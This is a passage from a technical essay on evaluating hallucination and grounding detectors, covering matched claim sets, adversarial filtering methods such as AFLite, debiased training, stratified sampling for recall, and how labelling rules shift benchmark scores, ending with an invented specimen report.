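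The pattern is plausible even without a reference answer. A wrong number may be a tiny edit, but a detector can often catch it by searching the source for that number. A long, loosely worded inference is harder to look up. Some small edits are also difficult to catch. For example, checking the DROP answer that names the wrong football team requires comparing two field goals. Difficulty therefore depends less on the size of the edit than on the work needed to check the claim, which may involve finding a word, connecting two sentences, comparing quantities or establishing that the source never supports an inference. A test should include claims that require each kind of check and report recall for each kind.

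### From a name swap to a matched set

The museum example can also show how these rules improve a weak negative. Suppose an article contains the sentence "Keller joined the museum as a volunteer in 1987 and became its director in 1992." This supports the claim "Keller was a volunteer at the museum in 1990."

A FactCC-style swap might produce "Bregenz was a volunteer at the museum in 1990." A reader can reject this without the source, because a town can't volunteer. Cao and Wang avoid this problem by replacing a name only with another of the same type, so the claim might become "Brandt was a volunteer at the museum in 1990", where Brandt is someone else in the article. This claim looks normal, but if Brandt appears only in unsupported claims, a detector can learn to flag the name without checking the source.

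A better error keeps Keller's name and changes her job: "Keller was the director of the museum in 1990." Both claims have nine words, and the article mentions both jobs. To remove any remaining cue in the claims, the auditor writes a second article: "Keller joined the museum as its director in 1987 and became a volunteer in 1992."

| Claim | First article | Second article |
|---|---|---|
| Keller was a volunteer at the museum in 1990. | Supported | Unsupported |
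| Keller was the director of the museum in 1990. | Unsupported | Supported |

A rule that uses only the claim scores 50%, and so does a rule that uses only the article. The two articles contain exactly the same words in a different order, so a rule that uses only the claim and a list of the article's words gives each claim the same verdict with both articles and also scores 50%. The earlier number rule flags all four examples because 1990 is in neither article.

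A detector could still take a shortcut by accepting whichever job comes first, because both articles first mention the job Keller held in 1990. Adding the same two claims about 1995 removes this shortcut, because the job mentioned second is correct for that year. The detector then has to work out which job belongs to which period, much as it would for the ultrasound error.

The auditor can write many such sets about different people, places and events, varying the sentence patterns so that a detector can't learn a template. People who don't know the intended labels should then check every combination. A claim-only classifier should score exactly 50% on the finished test, and any other result means an example is missing, duplicated or mislabelled.

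## Filtering out examples that a shallow model can solve

A matched set of claims and sources prevents detectors from using shortcuts based on the claim alone, but someone has to build the test that way from the start. A developer who already has thousands of synthetic negatives can instead use adversarial filtering, which replaces or deletes the ones that a simple classifier gets right. The developer doesn't have to list the suspected cues in advance, because the classifier learns them.

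### Replacing the easy negatives

The method comes from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a multiple-choice test of common sense with 113,000 questions. Each question gives the start of a video caption, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano, and four possible endings. Usually one is the real ending and a language model wrote the other three. The filter chose the false endings as follows:

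1. For each caption, the language model writes 1,023 false endings, and the program picks nine of them.
2. The program splits the captions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trains a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from false ones.
4. In the test part, it looks for false endings that the classifier finds less convincing than the real one. It replaces up to two per caption with others from the pool that the classifier finds more convincing.
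5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new splits until the classifier stops getting worse.

This filter compares false endings with real ones, which HaluEval's filter does not do. The classifier combined four small models that used stylistic features, including length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings, which was necessary because they rated a third of the machine-written ones as likely. On the finished test, people scored 88% and the best models scored less than 60%.

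BERT appeared soon afterwards and scored 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending, compared with 25% for guessing. The original filter had removed only the traces that its small models could detect.

When the filter was run again with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, because it could still recognise even the best false endings in the pool. The same filter brought BERT below 30% when a stronger language model, GPT, generated the endings. Filtering can only choose among the candidates it has, so it is less effective when the model generating them is weak.

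HellaSwag used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and it added passages from how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. The filter still had to be about as strong as the model under test. In a trial on the how-to articles, the larger BERT scored 63% when a smaller BERT did the filtering.

### Removing predictable examples

Replacement needs a large pool of spare negatives. AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, only removes examples, so a developer can apply it to a finished dataset. It first fine-tunes a language model on a small part of the data and uses it to turn every other example into a list of numbers, called features. *WinoGrande* spent 6,000 of its 53,000 examples on this step and then discarded them. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the rest:

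1. Split the examples at random, train a linear classifier on the features of one part, and predict the labels of the other.
2. Repeat this many times with new splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided they reach a threshold.
5. Start again with the remaining examples. Stop when too few reach the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

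The features stay the same, so each classifier takes little compute to train. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models reason about the order of events, used 20 repetitions and removed examples that scored above 0.8.

The museum article can illustrate one round, with invented counts. In the article, Keller joined as a volunteer in 1987 and became director in 1992. Suppose the classifiers see only the claims, "not" is more common in unsupported claims, and each claim is held out 20 times.

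| Claim | Label | Correct predictions | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller did not join the museum in 1987. | Unsupported | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | Remove |
| Keller joined the finest museum on the lake. | Unsupported | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | Remove |
| Keller was a volunteer at the museum in 1990. | Supported | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | Keep |
| Keller was the director of the museum in 1990. | Unsupported | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | Keep |
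| Keller was not the director in 1990. | Supported | 3 of 20 | 0.15 | Keep |

With a limit of one removal per round, the filter would remove only the first claim. Classifiers trained without that claim would then rescore the others.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, using features from a RoBERTa model given both the premise and the hypothesis. They then trained and tested new models on the remaining examples.

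| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, premise and hypothesis | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 |

The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% when trained on 92,000 randomly chosen examples. The hypothesis-only score also fell a lot, but at 48.5% it is still well above the one-third expected from guessing, so AFLite removed only some of the clues to the label in the hypotheses.

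Filtered data can also be useful for training. RoBERTa trained on a more lightly filtered SNLI, with 182,000 examples, scored 46.3% on one group of HANS examples in which word matching gives the wrong answer. It scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random subset of the same size.

### Asking people to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used new examples written by people instead of filtering old ones. Each writer received a passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label. A model classified it immediately, and the writer saw the model's probabilities. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked each hypothesis that the model got wrong, and a third settled disagreements. The test set contains only confirmed examples that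 the model misclassified.

After each of the three rounds, the team trained a stronger model on the new data for the next writers to fool. The table shows RoBERTa's score on each round's test set, where guessing would get 33%.

| Round | Model the writers had to fool | Both texts, all training data | Hypothesis only, all training data | Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
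| 1 | BERT | 73.8% | 49.7% | 33.1% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 48.9% | 46.3% | 29.4% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 44.4% | 42.8% | 32.2% |

The last column shows that the cues from SNLI and MultiNLI no longer help. But a hypothesis-only model that also learns from the new examples beats guessing in every round, so the writers left new cues. In rounds 2 and 3, the full model, which reads both texts, does only slightly better. Nie and colleagues conclude that these examples were too hard for the models of the time. They may be right, but the small gap also means that most of the full model's success in those rounds could have come from the hypothesis alone.

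### What the filter should see

All three methods can work on grounding data. To use replacement, a developer would have the same model write a supported claim and perhaps 20 unsupported ones for each source, then replace the unsupported claims that a classifier easily distinguishes from the supported one. With AFLite, the developer would score the claims in an existing benchmark, keeping all claims about one source on the same side of each split. In the third method, human writers would receive a source and a label, and write claims until the classifier made a mistake. People have to check the results of all three methods, because a search for unsupported claims that look supported will also find some that are supported.

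If the aim is to remove leakage, the classifier should be given only the claim. Take the unsupported claim that Keller was the director in 1990. A claim-only classifier can't identify the error, so the claim stays in the test. A classifier that is also given the article may identify it by comparing the dates, and the filter would then delete a valid test of grounding. Detectors' scores would fall partly because the test had lost examples that they solve properly.

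AFLite's features for SNLI came from both the premise and the hypothesis, and the models in *Adversarial NLI* also took both as input. This helps explain why their filters lowered ordinary scores so much but still left cues in the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues suggest a baseline that warns human writers when an example seems to rely on an overused pattern, which is closer to what a grounding test needs. A claim-only classifier could provide these warnings.

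A second filter could remove examples that a model can solve from the overlap in words and numbers between the claim and the source. But a year that doesn't appear in the source is real evidence that a claim lacks support, so removing every such example would leave out a common kind of error. It's safer to keep these examples and score them separately.

Filtering can leave too few examples to score a detector precisely. AFLite removed 83% of SNLI's training examples. Removing the same share of the 900 examples in HaluBench's RAGTruth part would leave about 150.

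FaithBench is a 2025 collection of summaries by ten language models. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), it uses articles whose summaries existing hallucination detectors had often disagreed about, and people then labelled the errors. Those detectors judge a summary against its article, so this selects for difficulty but doesn't specifically remove claim-only cues. It also tends to leave out errors that every detector misses, since the detectors agree on those. With the study's own prompt, the balanced accuracy of language models as judges ranged from 60.8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 84.0% for o3-mini-high. These scores are useful for comparing judges on disputed cases, but they don't estimate how often a judge would be right about ordinary summaries.

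### What can go wrong

A filter can reverse a cue instead of removing it. In the museum table, the filter removes the unsupported claim with "not" and keeps the supported one. Suppose 100 claims contain "not", 80 of them unsupported. If one pass removes 70 of the unsupported claims and none of the supported ones, 10 unsupported and 20 supported claims remain, so "not" becomes a sign of support. Gururangan and colleagues described this problem for the word "no".

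AFLite's repeated rounds partly solve this problem, because the next set of classifiers can learn the reversed cue and remove some of the supported claims too. When the cue is known, Gururangan and colleagues prefer to balance it across labels. Here, keeping a random 20 of the 80 unsupported claims would balance the cue and leave 40 examples instead of 30. Whichever method the developer uses, they should then train and test a new claim-only classifier on the remaining data, preferably one stronger than the filter.

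Filtering also tends to keep mislabelled examples, because a good classifier disagrees with the wrong label, which makes the example look difficult. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this by filtering four test sets with each of 18 models. They trained the filter's classifiers only on separate training data, which is sensible for any test set. SNLI and MultiNLI have five human labels per test example, and the stronger the filter model, the less those labels agreed on the examples that remained. The researchers couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

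People can relabel the examples left after filtering, which takes less work than relabelling the whole set. Phang and colleagues also suggest collecting more labels for disputed examples and testing whether a model predicts the spread of those labels. Automatic label checks are instead biased toward easy examples. *FaithLens* (2025), which trains a detector on synthetic data, keeps an example only if the generated verdict matches the known label. It warns that this can retain too many easy examples, so it adds a separate filter for variety.

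The filtered test may also be unfair to some detectors. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test set with a model and then evaluated a separately trained copy of that model, the copy usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. With one of the strongest filters, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, so small differences could decide the ranking.

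This doesn't always change which model ranks first. BERT was still the best model on HellaSwag, even though it was also the filter. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different filter models, and advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it. A claim-only filter should reduce the unfairness, because it doesn't select examples where a particular model misreads the source, but Phang and colleagues didn't test this.

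Bowman and Dahl (2021) raise the more basic objection, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, that examples that current models fail are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. If the filter model catches every changed number, the filtered test may contain none, and then it won't lower the score of a new detector that can't compare numbers. A detector can even score higher by making different mistakes from the filter model, without making fewer.

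A harder test can separate good detectors with less labelling. Bowman and Dahl point out that reliably detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. But a low average score doesn't show that the test measures grounding, so the developer should keep the unfiltered set and check which kinds of error the filter removed.

### Keeping the data and changing the training

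A developer who wants a better detector can also leave the cues in the training data and make the detector rely on them less, most simply by dropping some training examples. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched SNLI's hypotheses for words and short patterns that predict a label. For example, hypotheses containing "nobody" are labelled contradiction 99.7% of the time. They removed every training example containing a pattern that predicted a label more often than a chosen threshold, then retrained three models. The table shows the results for one of these models, ESIM. In the easy part of the test, the patterns in the hypothesis indicate the correct label, and in the hard part they indicate a wrong one.

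| Remove patterns that predict a label more than | Training data left | Full test | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 100% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| 80% of the time | 67.4% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| 70% of the time | 43.8% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
| 60% of the time | 19.8% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 63.6% |
| 50% of the time | 4.0% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% |

Light filtering improved performance on the hard part and lowered overall performance only slightly. Stricter filtering narrowed the gap between the two parts, but mainly by making the model worse on the easy one. The last row has the smallest gap but the worst scores on both parts, so developers should look at the hard-part score as well as the gap.

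*HypoNLI* also explores adversarial debiasing, which keeps all the examples. A second classifier learns to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis, and training changes that representation to make the prediction fail. But a word can be both a cue to the label and part of the claim's meaning. If training removes information about "not" to stop a detector from using it as a cue, the detector also can't compare a negated claim with its source.

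Product of experts avoids erasing anything. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model on the cues alone. For grounding, this would be a claim-only classifier. They then freeze it and train the main model on the combined prediction of the two:

combined(c) = p(c) × b(c) / Σₖ p(k) × b(k)

Here p(c) is the probability that the main model gives label c, b(c) is the probability that the cue model gives it, and the sum is over all labels. After training, the developer uses only the main model.

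Suppose a claim contains "not", and the cue model therefore gives "unsupported" a probability of 0.9, while the main detector gives it 0.5. The combined probability is 0.9. If the claim is unsupported, the training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) is 0.11, compared with 0.69 for the main detector alone. Because the loss is already low, it would fall only slightly further if the main detector also learned the cue.

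If the claim is supported, the combined probability of the correct label is only 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. To raise that probability to 0.5, the main detector has to give "supported" a probability of 0.9, which it can do reliably only by using the source.

The formula assumes that, among examples with the same label, the cue is unrelated to the rest of the example. When Clark and colleagues built a dataset that broke this assumption, the main model learned to cancel out the cue model. With three labels and an uninformative cue, it gave the label indicated by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given 33%. A grounding detector with this bias would treat "not" as mild evidence that a claim is supported. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the cue model on each example raised the average from 22.5% to 34.5%.

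The cue model can be trained without knowing the cues in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak model trained on the ordinary task, which learns the shortcuts on its own. For grounding, a weak model that reads the source may also learn some genuine comparisons, which would weaken the training signal for the main detector to learn them.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that its method reduced agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.0%, while SNLI accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%. These results are less informative than they appear. The method gives less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, which is closer to a simpler baseline that Clark and colleagues tested than to a product of experts, which multiplies predictions. The paper also gives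 the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. A perfect classifier would agree with that model exactly as often as the model is right, so without knowing which figure is correct, a reader can't tell how much agreement to expect from a model that ignores the hypothesis-only cues. The paper also describes its test of different weighting strengths as simulated.

Debiased training can repair a detector, but it doesn't change the test set, which can even make the better detector look worse. ESIM's score on the full SNLI test fell from 87.6% to 86.2% after light removal, although it improved on the examples where the cues were misleading. A developer choosing by the full score would have kept the version that relied more on the cues.

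## Combining both kinds of error in one evaluation and reporting it

To say how many errors a detector will catch in use, a developer has to measure its recall on natural errors, and needs enough of them for a precise figure. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a diagnostic method for an uncommon disease. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a standard formula for the number of cases:

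n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / L²

Here r is the expected recall, L is the acceptable margin on either side, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a recall near 80% and a margin of 5 points, n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246 errors. If 5% of responses contain an error, people have to label about 4,900 responses to find that many. A table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives 264 cases for the same precision, so 246 is slightly too low.

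Synthetic errors are attractive because human labels are expensive. If two people spend five minutes each on every response and earn $25 an hour, as RAGTruth's annotators did, the labels cost about $20,000, and the developer has to pay again when a new model starts making different errors.

### Labelling fewer responses

Stratified sampling can reduce the labelling needed without changing the errors. The developer uses a lightweight screening program to divide the responses into groups and labels a larger share of the group where errors are common. The developer then weights each labelled response by the number of responses it represents.

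In this invented example, an assistant has written 20,000 responses in a month, and the screen marks 2,000 of them as suspicious.

| Group | Responses | Labelled at random | Errors found | Errors the tested detector caught | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 375 | 2 |
| Remainder | 18,000 | 1,800 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The estimated number of errors is 450 × 2 + 10 × 10 = 1,000. The detector caught an estimated 375 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 800 of them, so its recall is 80%. Without the weights, the recall estimate would be 380/460, or 83%, because the sample contains too many of the errors that the screen finds easily. The weighted estimate has a margin of about 5 points and needs 2,800 labels instead of 4,900.

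The saving depends on how good the screen is. A weaker screen leaves more errors in the large remainder, where each error found has a large weight. Even in this example, if the detector had caught two of the ten errors in the remainder instead of five, its estimated recall would have been 77%.

The method fails if the tested detector does the screening and people label only what it flags. In the example, nobody would read the 200 responses with errors that it missed, and its measured recall would be 100%. A screen similar to the tested detector causes a milder version of this problem, so the developer should use a different kind of screen and always label a random sample of the responses it doesn't flag. That sample has to be large, because if people read 300 of the 18,000 responses and find no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 180 undiscovered errors.

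### Keeping the two scores apart

The headline figure should come from natural errors, weighted to match ordinary use. Belikova and Rykov consider natural errors closest to real use but hard to control, and see synthetic ones as a way to cover chosen error types. If one error in 200 is a wrong unit of measurement, a sample of 246 natural errors will contain only one or two, so the developer can insert 100 wrong units into supported responses and measure recall on those. Inserted errors also allow controlled comparisons, such as testing whether the detector misses more errors when the relevant passage is at the end of a long document.

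Averaging the two scores produces a number with no clear meaning. A detector that catches 124 of 200 natural errors (62%) and 950 of 1,000 inserted ones (95%) has a combined recall of 89.5%. If the developer inserts another 4,000 errors and the detector again catches 95% of them, combined recall rises to 93.7%, although the detector hasn't changed. HaluBench's headline average has a similar weakness, since only one of its six parts contains natural errors.

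### How labels change the score

Both scores also depend on who labels the responses and by what rule. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* studies tests in which a model answers a question and a program labels the answer using a short reference answer. For the question of which city the River Yarra flows through, the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. A GPT-5-mini judge, told to count any claim that the reference doesn't support, labelled this correct answer a hallucination.

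A person labelled 900 answers by three small models for factual correctness, and the study compared these labels with those of several judges. Of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, 147 were correct, but GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of those as hallucinations under the strict rule. When its instructions allowed true additions, that number fell to 40, but it missed 17 real errors, up from none. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 28 correct answers under the strict rule and 24 under the looser one, so two strong judges can interpret the same instruction very differently.

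Another experiment shows that the additions themselves cause many of these mistakes. With the strict rule, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of 138 answers that two people had both accepted. After the researchers cut each answer down to its core, without adding or changing a word, it flagged 23.2%.

In a grounding test, by contrast, an unsupported addition is an error even if it is true, as the study acknowledges. A developer should therefore write down the rule for what counts as an error, then check a sample of the automatic labels against human labels that follow it.

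Wrong labels can raise or lower a detector's score. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and 40 of the right ones include a true addition. A strict labeller labels those 40 answers as hallucinations too. The table compares a perfect detector with a rule that flags long answers, which include 50 of the wrong answers and the 40 right ones with additions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy with correct labels | Balanced accuracy with strict labels |
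|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the 100 wrong answers | 100% | 86% |
| Flags long answers | 55% | 82% |

The strict labels almost eliminate the difference between a perfect detector and one that is barely better than guessing. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally how label errors affect AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, they add noise and at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5. For example, with equal classes and 10% of labels flipped at random, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes about 0.82. But if the labels and the detector share a bias, such as a tendency to treat long answers as wrong, AUROC can move in either direction and the ranking of detectors can change.

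In *The Illusion of Progress*, replacing word-overlap labels with a judge's labels lowered some detector scores and raised others. On Mistral-7B's answers, the token-probability detector scored much lower. On Llama's answers to the same questions, the score of a detector that averages uncertainty over the length of the answer rose from 0.521 to 0.605.

A language model that labels a benchmark can share a bias with the detector being tested. Chen and colleagues had a language model judge label their new benchmark, TRIVIA+, and about a quarter of its labels disagreed with the human ones. They then tested the same judge as a detector, with three examples added to its prompt. Its F1 was 0.692 with the human labels and 0.929 with the judge's labels, mainly because the detector and the labeller made the same mistakes. By contrast, flipping 15% of the human labels at random lowered its F1 to 0.613.

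### Seven requirements for a benchmark

Chen and colleagues propose that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have:

- natural errors
- test labels that people have verified
- tasks with long sources
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions and unsupported additions
- responses from several models
- several subject areas

They examined 23 existing benchmarks and found none that met all seven requirements. The requirement for flawed training labels rules out almost all of them. Such labels are useful for studying how to train detectors on imperfect data, but a developer who only wants to test a detector doesn't need them. RAGTruth meets the other six requirements in their comparison, although its sources are fairly short.

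TRIVIA+ was built to meet all seven. It has 3,224 answers by three models to questions from five datasets, and 35% of the answers are unfaithful to the source. Half the sources are longer than 2,800 characters, and the longest has 94,000. The labelling was difficult, and agreement on items labelled by three people was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Detectors did much worse on it than on HaluEval. AUROC fell from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.777 for the fine-tuned detector, and from 0.815 to 0.766 for the prompted judge. The judge had the highest F1, at 0.694, while a rule that flags everything would score 0.52. The fine-tuned detector's F1 of 0.663 is slightly inflated because Chen and colleagues chose its threshold on the test set.

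They also report that every detector gets sharply worse with long sources. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.621 for those over 5,000. But errors were also rarer with long sources, appearing in 28% of answers compared with 40% for short ones. If the judge had kept its overall recall and false-alarm rate at both lengths, its F1 would still have fallen from about 0.73 to 0.64, so rarer errors alone may explain its drop. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504, which is more than rarer errors can explain. That drop may be partly due to its training, because the team had to leave out the longest 16% of the training examples.

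The seven requirements don't include a check for leaks, and TRIVIA+ has a leak because the source dataset helps predict whether an answer is faithful. In the part based on DROP, 50% of the answers are unfaithful, compared with 14% in the part based on COVID-QA. Ranking answers only by which dataset the question came from gives an AUROC of about 0.66. A developer should therefore report scores for each source dataset separately.

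The requirements also don't cover how a benchmark chooses its examples. To find more errors, TRIVIA+ kept only questions on which the largest model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. Detectors' AUROC varied by no more than 0.05 with the amount of overlap, which suggests that overlap has little effect on difficulty. But TRIVIA+ includes no sample of the excluded questions, so nobody can reweight it to estimate how a detector would perform on all the questions.

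### A specimen report

A report on a detector can fit on one page. The report below is invented, including the detector, Lindau-1, and all its results. It continues the example of the 20,000 responses, which here are a support assistant's answers based on product manuals.

| Item | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Labelling rule | The manual must support every fact in the answer; true additions count as errors |
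| Labels | Two people read each answer without seeing Lindau-1's verdict; a third settled disagreements |
| Origin of natural errors | One month of ordinary answers by one model; an unrelated program did the screening |
| Origin of synthetic errors | People edited 200 supported answers; others confirmed each error |
| Threshold | Fixed before testing, on an earlier month's answers |
| Natural errors, suspicious group | Caught 375 of 450: 83% (80–86%) |
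| Natural errors, remainder | Caught 5 of 10: 50% (24–76%) |
| **Natural errors, weighted recall** | **80% (75–85%)** |
| False-alarm rate, weighted | 5.0% (4.2–5.8%) |
| Precision, weighted | 46% (41–51%) |
| Synthetic: wrong unit of measurement | Caught 91 of 100: 91% (84–95%) |
| Synthetic: correct fact attached to the wrong product | Caught 58 of 100: 58% (48–67%) |
| Claim-only baseline, natural errors | AUROC 0.57 (0.54–0.60) |
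| Claim-only baseline, synthetic errors | AUROC 0.54 (0.48–0.60) |
| Unrelated manual substituted | Rejected 470 of 500 answers it had accepted: 94% (92–96%) |
| Manual edited to support a flagged answer | Accepted 71 of 100: 71% (61–79%) |

The claim-only scores are close to chance, so the wording of the answers reveals little about the labels. The exchanged manuals show that Lindau-1 usually needs a relevant source before it accepts an answer. One weakness is that it still flagged 29 of 100 answers after the manuals were edited to support them. Precision is below 50% despite the low false-alarm rate because only 5% of the answers contain an error.

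The developer could reasonably summarise the results as: "In one month of this assistant's output, Lindau-1 flagged about 80% of the answers that had unsupported claims, and slightly under half of its flags were correct. It often missed facts attached to the wrong product. We have not tested it on other assistants."
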